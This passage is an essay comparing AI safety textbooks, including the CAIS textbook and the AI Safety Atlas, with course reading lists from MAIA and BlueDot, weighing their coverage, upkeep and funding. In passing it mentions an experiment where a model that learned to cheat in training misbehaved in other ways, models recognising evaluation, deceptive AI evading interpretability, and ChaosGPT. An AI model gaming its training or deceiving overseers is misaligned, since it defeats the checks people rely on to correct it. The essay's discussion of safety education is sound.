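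These lists have always included material from outside the forums. The *Technical AI Safety Reading List*, another group's adaptation of the Cambridge syllabus, has 21 required readings, counting a two-part lecture as one. Ten link to LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, and most of the rest are papers, company blog posts and articles on personal websites.

### Two organisations' lists in 2026

MIT AI Alignment (MAIA), a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs a reading group that also uses the name AI Safety Fundamentals. The summer 2026 version of MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) has eight weekly meetings and a self-paced introduction to machine learning. Students do any required reading during the meetings and have no set work outside them. According to MAIA (2026), about ten students meet with two facilitators during term, and dinner is included. Summer groups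 are smaller and meet online.

MAIA relies much less on the forums than the Cambridge course did. Its weeks on inner alignment, threat models and governance have 14 core readings, none of which MAIA credits to a forum. *Week 3*, for example, assigns a video by Robert Miles, who makes explanatory films about AI safety, and three reports on experiments by Anthropic, one of them with Redwood Research.

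BlueDot Impact, an organisation that grew out of the Cambridge programme, now offers several courses. Most people start with *AGI Strategy*, which takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks. Each unit has three hours of reading and writing and a two-hour video call with about eight other participants. *Technical AI Safety* takes 30 hours and is for people with some knowledge of how developers train language models. *Frontier AI Governance* takes 40 hours.

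BlueDot says it has trained 12,000 people, far more than either textbook's known courses have reached. Its courses are free but, unlike the textbooks, require an account to open the full material.

### Topic by topic

The table compares the outlines of the two textbooks with MAIA's summer list and BlueDot's AGI Strategy course. Each chapter, week or unit counts once, under its main subject. "Part" means a topic comes up inside a chapter, week or unit about something else, and "none" means it has no clear place in the outline.

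| Topic | CAIS textbook (8 chapters) | The Atlas (9 chapters) | MAIA list (8 weeks and an introduction) | AGI Strategy (5 units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning basics | 1 | Part | 1 | None |
| AI progress and forecasts | Part | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overview of risks and remedies | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Misuse | Part | Part | Part | Part |
| Alignment and other technical safety | 1 | 5 | 4 | Part |
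| Safety engineering | 1 | Part | None | Part |
| Complex systems and systemic risk | 1 | Part | Part | Part |
| Ethics | 1 | Part | None | None |
| Economics and game theory | 1 | Part | None | Part |
| Governance | 1 | 1 | 1 | Part |
| Careers and other | None | None | 1 | 2 |

The counts are a better guide to priorities than to depth. Chapters of the CAIS textbook average 68 printed pages, or more than three hours of reading, which is longer than a week's reading on most lists. The last column also understates what BlueDot teaches, because it leaves out BlueDot's separate technical and governance courses and its two-hour course on AI basics.

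By this count, the Atlas looks more like MAIA's list than like the CAIS textbook. Five of the Atlas's nine chapters cover technical safety, as do four of the nine parts of MAIA's list. The two are similar because BlueDot's course inspired the Atlas's structure, as the Atlas team wrote in its first application on Manifund. So the CAIS textbook differs most from the others in coverage, and a reader who switches from a reading list to the Atlas will find much the same subjects.

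Only Hendrycks's CAIS textbook gives whole chapters to safety engineering, complex systems, ethics and collective action. BlueDot names a unit after defence in depth, one of the engineering principles in that textbook. The course outline in BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* lists three layers for that unit: preventing dangerous training, constraining dangerous capabilities and withstanding dangerous actions. The outline doesn't mention accident models or reliability calculations, though, so participants learn the principle without the theory behind it.

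Ethics is the biggest gap in both lists. The nearest thing in AGI Strategy is an opening lesson called "What future do you want?" Neither outline mentions competing definitions of fairness or what to do when moral theories disagree.

The lists are better on some practical subjects. MAIA's *Week 7* covers whether existing law can hold developers responsible for the harm their systems cause, and whether US export controls have slowed Chinese AI. Hendrycks covers liability too, but more briefly. Both organisations' lists end with material on how to start working in the field, and neither textbook has a chapter on that.

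The lists also include new research sooner. MAIA's week on inner alignment covers a 2025 experiment in which a model that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave in other ways. The CAIS textbook was published too early to include it.

### One vocabulary, one level and clear connections

The first argument for a textbook is consistent vocabulary. After seven weeks of the 2021 course, participants often said they were still confused about inner and outer alignment and about "mesa-optimisers", which are trained models that pursue goals of their own. They also struggled with two proposals for supervising advanced AI. The Atlas team's complaint about inconsistent terms therefore seems justified, although these ideas are difficult however they are explained.

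A textbook only partly solves the problem of inconsistent terminology. Hendrycks uses the terms "malicious use" and "proxy gaming", while the Atlas uses "misuse" and "reward hacking". Hendrycks also uses "alignment" more narrowly than most researchers do. Readers who move on to the other book or to the research will still have to learn the other terms. The Atlas is more helpful because it defines several of the competing terms side by side.

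Keeping to a single level of difficulty is harder in either form. In Ngo's fifth week, a 15-minute blog post comes just before a 40-minute research paper. But the organisers grouped people with similar backgrounds, and for one topic Ngo set different readings for people who already understood it. A book can't adjust to its reader like that. The Atlas also varies in difficulty, since its later chapters are more technical. The plan was to deal with this by providing a one-page summary of each chapter, a one-paragraph summary of each section, and appendices for algorithms and proofs.

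The textbooks have a clearer advantage in connecting ideas. According to Grey and colleagues' outline, the Atlas introduces specification gaming in the chapter on risks, returns to it in the chapter on specification, and uses the limits of the proposed solutions to set up the next two chapters. A list of separate articles can't do this as well, because each author wrote without knowing what the student would read next.

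A good curator can still supply some of the connections. In 2021, Ngo used a talk by the researcher Paul Christiano as a map of the field, and in later weeks showed where each technique fitted on it. BlueDot offers more choice but less of this continuity. In its unit on pathways to harm, participants choose among power concentration, gradual disempowerment, pandemics and the collapse of critical infrastructure. Two people in the same discussion may therefore have read about different dangers. They can explain these to each other, but later lessons can't depend on both having read about the same one.

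Textbook writers also have to work at connecting concepts. In their 2025 appeal, Grey and colleagues wrote that these connections had helped students most, and that the early Atlas chapters didn't have enough of them.

### Do students prefer a single text?

The Atlas team has some evidence that learners prefer a textbook to a reading list. In its first Manifund application, the team reported that 90% of ML4Good participants preferred a test version of the book to BlueDot's materials. It also said that students overwhelmingly chose one organised text over a list of links when offered both.

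These results are encouraging, but the team didn't say how many people answered, and one of the book's authors had taught at those bootcamps. BlueDot has also changed its courses since then. Students may have preferred the Atlas because it was quicker to read, which is a good reason to like it but doesn't show that they learned more.

The team also blamed reading lists for people dropping out. Markov Grey had been in groups that started with 10 to 12 people and often had only two or three regular members by the end. The usual complaints were that students couldn't keep up and that the advertised reading times were much too short. The extra hours that participants reported in 2021 support the second complaint, though some participants probably did optional reading.

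But the attendance in 2021 shows that a reading list doesn't have to lead to such high losses. Most of the 2021 groups had the same syllabus, yet a few shrank to almost nothing while others did very well. The organisers mostly blamed poorly matched groups, awkward meeting times and weak facilitation. A textbook would save students some time, but it wouldn't fix any of those problems.

Comments from course organisers mostly favour the textbooks, partly because the Atlas team collected many of these comments. Josh Thorsteinson, the organiser in Vancouver, praised the Atlas as systematic, centralised and concise. A facilitator in Moscow who had switched to the Atlas from the usual reading list called its writers a lifesaver. In 2024, facilitators from 13 university groups asked for PDFs, printed materials and discussion guides, which are much easier to produce from one text than from 30 websites.

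Ryan Kidd, who helps run the research training programme MATS, had a more mixed view. Kidd gave money to the Atlas and thought student groups needed ready-made courses, but also called BlueDot's courses "great" and suggested that regularly updated university courses could be just as valuable. Kidd saw the options as healthy competition and didn't expect one to replace the others.

BlueDot Impact makes a similar case against long reading lists when it advertises *The Future of AI*, a 90-minute course for people with no technical background. It promises to replace "weeks of confusing articles" with clear explanations.

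### Original arguments and visible disagreement

A reading list lets students read an argument as its author made it, including the caveats that summaries often omit. The talk based on the Atlas, for example, left out important facts about two biosecurity studies. Students who read the original can also judge how confident the author was and what evidence the author had.

The reading lists also contain many summaries. One required reading in the 2021 adaptation is a researcher's summary of another group's research agenda. Ngo assigned someone else's 30-minute explanation of a long report on AI timelines rather than the report itself, and often assigned only a few sections of a longer work.

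The lists have since moved further in this direction. The 2021 adaptation required Bostrom's own paper on why AI systems with very different goals might seek similar kinds of power. MAIA's Week 4 covers the same ideas with a short explainer and a Robert Miles video, and Bostrom's paper is only a recommended extra. BlueDot Impact's Unit 4 likewise uses introductions with titles such as "What is AI alignment?" This probably makes the courses easier, but it weakens the argument that their students read the original sources.

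Reading lists have a more convincing advantage when experts disagree, because each side can make its argument in its own words without the other softening it. MAIA's *Week 6* begins with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, arguing for understanding the inside of AI models. It ends with Neel Nanda, who leads research on the subject at Google DeepMind but argues that it will never reliably catch a deceptive AI. Students are supposed to finish the week able to argue for and against relying on this research.

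On international policy, BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* pairs an open letter calling for an AI treaty with a chapter from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, which expects the US government to take charge of building superintelligence. Redwood Research's *AI Futurism Reading List* includes a LessWrong post accusing Anthropic of quietly backing away from its safety commitments, and an interview in which Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, discusses whether people can trust the company. A textbook author might reasonably leave out a dispute like that because the material could be out of date within months.

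The range of opinion still depends on who chooses the readings. All five core readings in MAIA's week on threat models are by people who take catastrophic risk seriously, and none argues that the danger is exaggerated. The closest thing to a sceptical source is a study far down the list of further readings. In it, the research organisation RAND found that the chatbots of the time made no significant difference to plans for a biological attack.

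A reader noticed a similar problem in Ngo's second week. Every required reading assumed that advanced AI would have large-scale goals, and the reader had learned to question this only from an essay in an earlier round. Without that comment, participants might have thought this open question was settled.

The 2021 feedback gives a rough idea of how the readings affected people's opinions. Of the respondents, 42% had become more concerned about AI risk, 5% had become less concerned, and about half hadn't changed their minds. This could mean the arguments were good, the selection was one-sided, or both. A textbook can be one-sided too, and its author also decides how opposing views are described. But a careful author can include opposing evidence, as the Atlas does on whether AI helps people make biological weapons.

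### Swapping out a reading

Ngo responded to the reader's comment by replacing one of the readings with Carlsmith's report. The exchange took three short comments. A textbook author with the same problem would have to write a new passage and check that later chapters still made sense.

MAIA also updates its list quickly. In spring 2026, according to MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the week on interpretability and evaluations included general tests of what models can do and tend to do. By summer, the description had replaced these with topics including natural language autoencoders, which put a model's internal states into words, and evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. The descriptions of the other weeks stayed the same, apart from a new title for the first week. The Atlas's outline of its interpretability chapter mentions neither autoencoders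 nor evaluation awareness.

Reading lists can go out of date even though they are easy to update. MAIA dates all five core readings in its governance week to 2023 or 2024, including one on how well export controls are working, although the optional readings are newer. Organisers have to notice that an article is out of date, find a better one and check that it suits beginners. Ngo had trouble finding a good post on goal-directed AI, and told readers that none of those available was fully satisfactory. When a good explanation is missing, a textbook author can write one instead of waiting for somebody else to do it, as the curator of a list must.

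Copying makes this worse because the copies don't change when the original does. The *Technical AI Safety Reading List* still requires the article on goal-directed AI that Ngo had made optional. A Northwestern University group took most of the material for its *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship* (2025) from BlueDot's course, and the *Alignment Fellowship F25* from TAISI, a group in Toronto, describes itself as almost a copy of another BlueDot syllabus. Borrowing a tested list is sensible for volunteers with little time, but it means that many courses that look independent share the same gaps.

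Curators often admit they are unsure of their choices. When MATS posted its strategy reading list on LessWrong, it said it wasn't confident that the list was the best possible version and asked for suggestions. It later cut the number of weeks and marked a few readings as essential, because many of its trainee researchers couldn't find time for everything. A general reader with a job would probably need an even shorter list.

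### Where the two forms overlap

The Atlas has close ties to the forums. Segerie posted the strategies chapter on the Alignment Forum, and LessWrong's collection of public materials includes early versions of two other chapters. The team's 2025 appeal lists both forums among the sources the team searches for new material, along with journals, podcasts, think tanks and the BlueDot and CAIS courses. *AI Safety Atlas Chapter 5* (2025), on evaluations, describes its task as synthesising "scattered resources".

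Forum posts also supply some of the Atlas's main arguments and examples. The strategies chapter uses them to show that researchers disagree about whether AI would seize power suddenly or people would lose control gradually. The production web, a story about an automated economy that slips out of human control, appeared in a LessWrong post by Andrew Critch before it appeared in the Atlas. That post is required reading in the fourth week of the 2021 adaptation. The Atlas tells much the same story at greater length and explains more of the background.

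The reading lists in turn include work by the textbooks' authors. One of MAIA's core readings on threat models is the paper on which the first chapter of the CAIS textbook is based. For its week on interpretability, MAIA recommends a post in which Segerie criticises most of the usual arguments for the subject. Fields Academy's *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a Canadian graduate course for 2026–27, lists Hendrycks's book as suggested reading, along with lecture notes from three universities.

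Combining the two forms is therefore easy and probably better than using either alone. Someone interested in how researchers look inside AI models could start with the Atlas's chapter, which explains the methods and their limits, and then read Segerie's criticism and the other readings from MAIA's sixth week. The chapter would teach them the terms those writers take for granted, so they could judge whether Amodei or Nanda has the better argument.

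## How the books are written, corrected and kept up to date

Keeping a textbook current takes much more work than replacing a link on a reading list. The Atlas team rewrites its chapters, while the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has left its textbook much as it was in 2024 and covers newer developments in a short course and a newsletter.

### Interpretive labour

The Atlas team justifies its work with the concept of interpretive labour, the effort it takes to understand someone else's idea, which Olah and Carter wrote about in 2017. When writers leave too much of this labour to their readers, the result is the research debt described earlier. In its 2025 appeal on Manifund, the team argued that writing an explanation takes the same effort for one reader as for thousands, while every new reader of a bad explanation has to do the hard work again. The team also thinks too few people write good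 explanations, because the work offers no clear career path and researchers seldom count it as a real contribution.

The Atlas team estimates that a proper update takes at least 20 hours per section. A chapter has three to five sections, so updating a chapter takes 60 to 100 hours or more. If the new version saves each reader one hour, roughly 60 to 100 readers would together save as much time as the team spent, and the Atlas has far more readers than that.

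But the field changes quickly, so the writers have to redo some of this work whenever a chapter goes out of date. A chapter that needs a full rewrite every year also needs those 60 to 100 readers every year. An old chapter can also waste readers' time if they learn something from it that is no longer true.

### From sources to a published chapter

An Atlas chapter goes through roughly these steps:

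1. The writers gather sources. For the evaluations chapter and parts of the risks chapter, they used AI tools to analyse hundreds of papers, posts, podcast transcripts and reports at once.
2. They write the text in Google Docs, where reviewers can comment on it line by line.
3. They export the document and run a script that converts it for the website. When they upload the result, the site rebuilds itself. Another tool produces a PDF.
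4. Readers rate the chapter and its individual sections, and the team sorts their requests for improvements.
5. The writers use the ratings and requests to decide what to rewrite.

In their instructions for contributors, Grey and colleagues ask people to make every change to the text in Google Docs, not in the website's files. This keeps a single master copy and lets a policy expert who has never used programming tools correct a sentence. In the working file for the governance chapter, by Martinet and colleagues, labels mark each quotation, definition and figure so that software can format them. Live charts have a still image alongside, presumably for the PDF.

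The team was struggling to keep up with new research by hand, so it started using AI to find sources. It says that student feedback improved, and quotes one student who liked the number of real examples and their citations. But the writers had also become more experienced by then, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the AI tools.

The team calls it "a big risk" that its material will go out of date faster than people can update it. If the AI tools don't help enough, the team expects to have to cover fewer topics or raise money for more researchers and editors. It describes the tools as mainly for finding and combining new material. Noticing that an old sentence has become false is a different task and harder to automate, because the sentence itself hasn't changed.

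### Who pays for the Atlas

The writers worked on the Atlas for seven or eight months without funding. In 2024, Ryan Kidd gave them a grant through Manifund, which lets selected people decide where some of its money goes. He gave the minimum the project needed, so that Markov Grey could start working on it full time. Kidd thought Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, was fairly unlikely to fund the project, but it did, and it is listed as the funder on the Atlas's home page. The two grants paid for the first six months of funded work.

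In comments on Manifund, Kidd anticipated most of the project's later difficulties. Kidd thought the Atlas would work best as an online resource that its writers kept updating, and that it would therefore need long-term funding and a permanent home. Kidd also wondered whether it should eventually become a wiki, and advised the team to recruit editors who knew AI strategy and governance. The team has followed some of this advice. CeSIA gave the book a home, and CeSIA's head of policy, Charles Martinet, became the lead author of the governance chapter.

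Long-term funding was harder to find. By 2025 the Atlas still had only one full-time worker, Grey, who handled everything from the writing to the website. The team asked for one of four budgets:

| Budget | Period | Chapters | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| €47,000 | 6 months | Update four | At least one video |
| €94,000 | 12 months | Update all nine and add one on cooperative AI | At least four videos, better discussion guides |
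| €134,000 | 12 months | Also add one on cybersecurity | Six to eight videos, a Chinese translation, paid discussion leaders |
| €183,000 | 12 months | Also add one on agent foundations | Nine or more videos, more translations, printed copies |

The two cheaper budgets would have kept the project dependent on one person. At 60 to 100 hours per chapter, updating all nine chapters would take 540 to 900 hours, or between a third and a little over half of a normal working year. One person could do that in theory, but they would also have to write a new chapter, make four videos at about 40 hours each and maintain the website.

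The two larger budgets would also have paid for contractors. They aren't quite comparable, because the €183,000 includes a 10% safety buffer and the €134,000 doesn't. Adding one would bring the smaller figure to about €148,000. Only the largest budget would have brought back agent foundations, the theoretical topic that the team had originally planned to cover.

The team doesn't appear to have announced which budget it received, if any. It has continued to produce new material, including the September 2025 paper on risks and a new draft of the governance chapter that adds Su Cizem as an author. But neither is one of the four chapters that the smallest budget was meant to improve (strategies, specification, generalization and interpretability), so they don't show how much of the plan the team carried out.

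The Atlas depends heavily on one person, which is probably a bigger threat to it than any single outdated passage. If Grey left, CeSIA would still have the text and the software, but someone else would have to learn how the nine chapters fit together before they could revise them well. A wiki would spread the work among more people, but it might bring back the inconsistent terms and missing connections that the book was supposed to fix.

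### A fixed textbook with newer material around it

The CAIS textbook has one named author, Hendrycks, and an academic publisher, Taylor & Francis. The book's website gives 2024 as the date to cite and doesn't name a funder.

The online text changed a little after its release. In May 2024, the contents list on the Center for AI Safety's *Take Action* page showed a section called "Timelines" near the start of the governance chapter. By April 2026, the list on the center's *Join the AISES course* page showed "Growth" in its place, and the section on computing power had moved towards the end. The printed book also discusses growth at that point, so Hendrycks probably made the change while preparing it for print. The change suits a printed book because forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive date quickly.

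With a fixed text, a teacher can prepare lectures once and use them for years, and two people who cite page 300 mean the same words. The Atlas is harder to cite precisely because its team had published no numbered editions in its online repository. Students who take the same course a year apart may read different chapters under the same title.

The disadvantage is that mistakes stay in print. The CAIS textbook still contains some numerical errors after publication by an academic press, such as the wrong payoff for peace in the chapter on collective action. A teacher can point this out in class, but the book's licence doesn't let anyone circulate a corrected version without permission.

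The Center for AI Safety publishes its newer material separately from the book. Hendrycks describes the Coursera course as an "abridged and updated" version of the book. News appears in the center's *AI Safety Newsletter*, which Hendrycks writes with Laura Hiscott for readers without a technical background. The issues of 27 October, 10 November and 24 November 2026 covered topics including AI and cybersecurity, the American midterm elections, and lawsuits over loss of control of AI.

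This arrangement takes much less work than rewriting a 544-page book, and a newsletter can respond to events within days. But readers have to connect the newer material to the book themselves. The governance chapter, for example, doesn't mark which paragraphs have become outdated in the past two years.

### How passages go out of date

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required companies building powerful AI models to share safety information with the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025 (OECD, *Executive Order 14179*, 2026). Ten months later, in November 2025, the older web version of the Atlas's section on national governance still described the order as if it were in force. CeSIA wrote there that the order's measures "will shape the future of AI development in the United States".

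The same section described a European code of practice for AI developers as still being written, although it was finished in 2025. It also reported a surge of new government AI safety institutes "in recent months", so later readers would have had to work out which months it meant.

The Atlas team already knew that the order had been revoked. In September 2025, the chapter's introductory page, by Martinet and colleagues, gave December 2024 as the date of its last update, but it also had a list of known errors in the chapter's AI-generated audio version, which included a warning that the Trump administration had revoked the order. The new draft in the team's working file and Grey and Segerie's paper on risks also mentioned the revocation.

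So the delay was in publishing the correction, not in noticing the mistake. A link to the new draft or one line at the top of the old section would have been enough. The Atlas has a newer website, so some readers may never have seen the outdated passage, but a search engine can easily send a newcomer to an old copy.

The new draft soon needed corrections too. In September 2025 it described the US AI Safety Institute as active and California's SB 53, which covers advanced AI, as a proposal. According to the *AI Governance Handbook*, the institute had been renamed in June 2025, and SB 53 is now law.

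American policy then changed direction again. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order that set up a federal framework for dealing with advanced models before their release (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, describes this order and a memorandum four days later as a more cautious approach, after a period in which companies had faced relatively few restrictions. Anyone who had corrected the Atlas in 2025 to say that the government had abandoned such oversight would have had to correct it again within about a year.

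The opening chapter of the CAIS textbook has an example that has aged less obviously. It tells the story of ChaosGPT, which was meant to destroy humanity but planned too badly to do any harm. The story is still true, but it has become a poor guide to what a malicious user could do with AI. According to Daily and colleagues, the ability of leading models to carry out cyberattacks had become a serious concern in Washington by the time of the June 2026 order. Hendrycks reasonably used the story to warn about more capable agents, but a reader in late 2026 might find it reassuring, because ChaosGPT's poor planning is easy to mistake for a lasting weakness of AI.

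### Finding and fixing mistakes

The Atlas has several ways of catching errors. Its two advisors are Vincent Corruble, a professor at Sorbonne University, and Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic. Reviewers can comment on drafts, teachers report what confuses their students, and CeSIA gives an email address for reporting errors in the audio.

The list of audio errors shows the value and limits of human checking. Someone listened to the recording and caught errors such as the confusion of frontier AI (today's most capable models) with AI that transforms the world. The list also includes a complaint about "a lot of slop" after the first half hour. Listing the faults is better than hiding them, but it helps only listeners who read the list before they start the recording.

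Most of the feedback comes from students, and their ratings are more useful for finding unclear passages than false ones. Usually only readers who already know the research notice what a clear explanation has left out.

Alejandro Acelas, a course organiser, noticed that an Atlas lecture on two biosecurity findings left out caveats. Acelas sent the comments to Charbel-Raphael Segerie, who encouraged Acelas to post them publicly on the team's funding page. An author mainly worried about raising money might have kept them private.

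The paper version of the risks chapter, which came out in September 2025, has a footnote with caveats about one of the two findings. Grey and Segerie thank Acelas in the acknowledgements but don't say whether the footnote was a response to the comment. The footnote gives useful context but omits Acelas's main objection to that finding. It also seems to include a detail that Acelas had mentioned about the other finding, which has no footnote. The chapter is more careful than the lecture, but someone should check the footnote against the original studies.

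One commenter on the 2024 application recommended setting aside time to collect in-depth feedback from many experts and work it into the text. The biosecurity case supports this. A specialist in each subject could probably read the relevant section in an afternoon, and would be more likely to find this kind of error than another hundred students rating the text. With one full-time worker, though, the team would have to take time away from writing to organise these reviews.

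### What dates quickly and what dates slowly

The team kept two drafts of the governance chapter in the same file, which makes it easy to see what stayed the same between them. The older draft has a section on five key issues: competition, proliferation, uncertainty, accountability and allocation. The newer draft has almost the same five, but renames competition "race dynamics" and allocation "power and wealth distribution".

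The material about particular companies and governments changed much more. The older draft had separate sections on Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety policies, while the newer one describes what twelve companies' policies have in common. The team also moved its accounts of European, American and Chinese rules into an appendix. That should make the chapter easier to maintain, since a new law will usually require changes to only a few pages of the appendix.

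Much of the CAIS textbook ages slowly, which is the main reason it can still be useful with so few revisions. The prisoner's dilemma, the arithmetic of reliability and the conflict between definitions of fairness will be as true in ten years as they are now. The parts to check first are its descriptions of what AI can do and how governments regulate it, along with any advice that depends on AI being unable to do something.

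Technical methods fall in between. For instance, the Atlas's 2023 chapter is still worth reading for the basic steps of training a chatbot with human feedback, but developers may no longer use them in the same form.

Whether a fact goes out of date can depend on how an author uses it. In their paper, Grey and Segerie report that in late 2024 OpenAI's o3 model scored 25% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, when the previous best was 2%. They use the score as one of several cases in which progress surprised the experts, and it is still just as good an example of that, though it would be badly out of date as a description of current AI.

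They similarly treat the revoked executive order as an example of how elections can undo safety policies that need to last for decades. The change of direction in June 2026 makes their account of American policy incomplete, but it is another example of the instability they describe.
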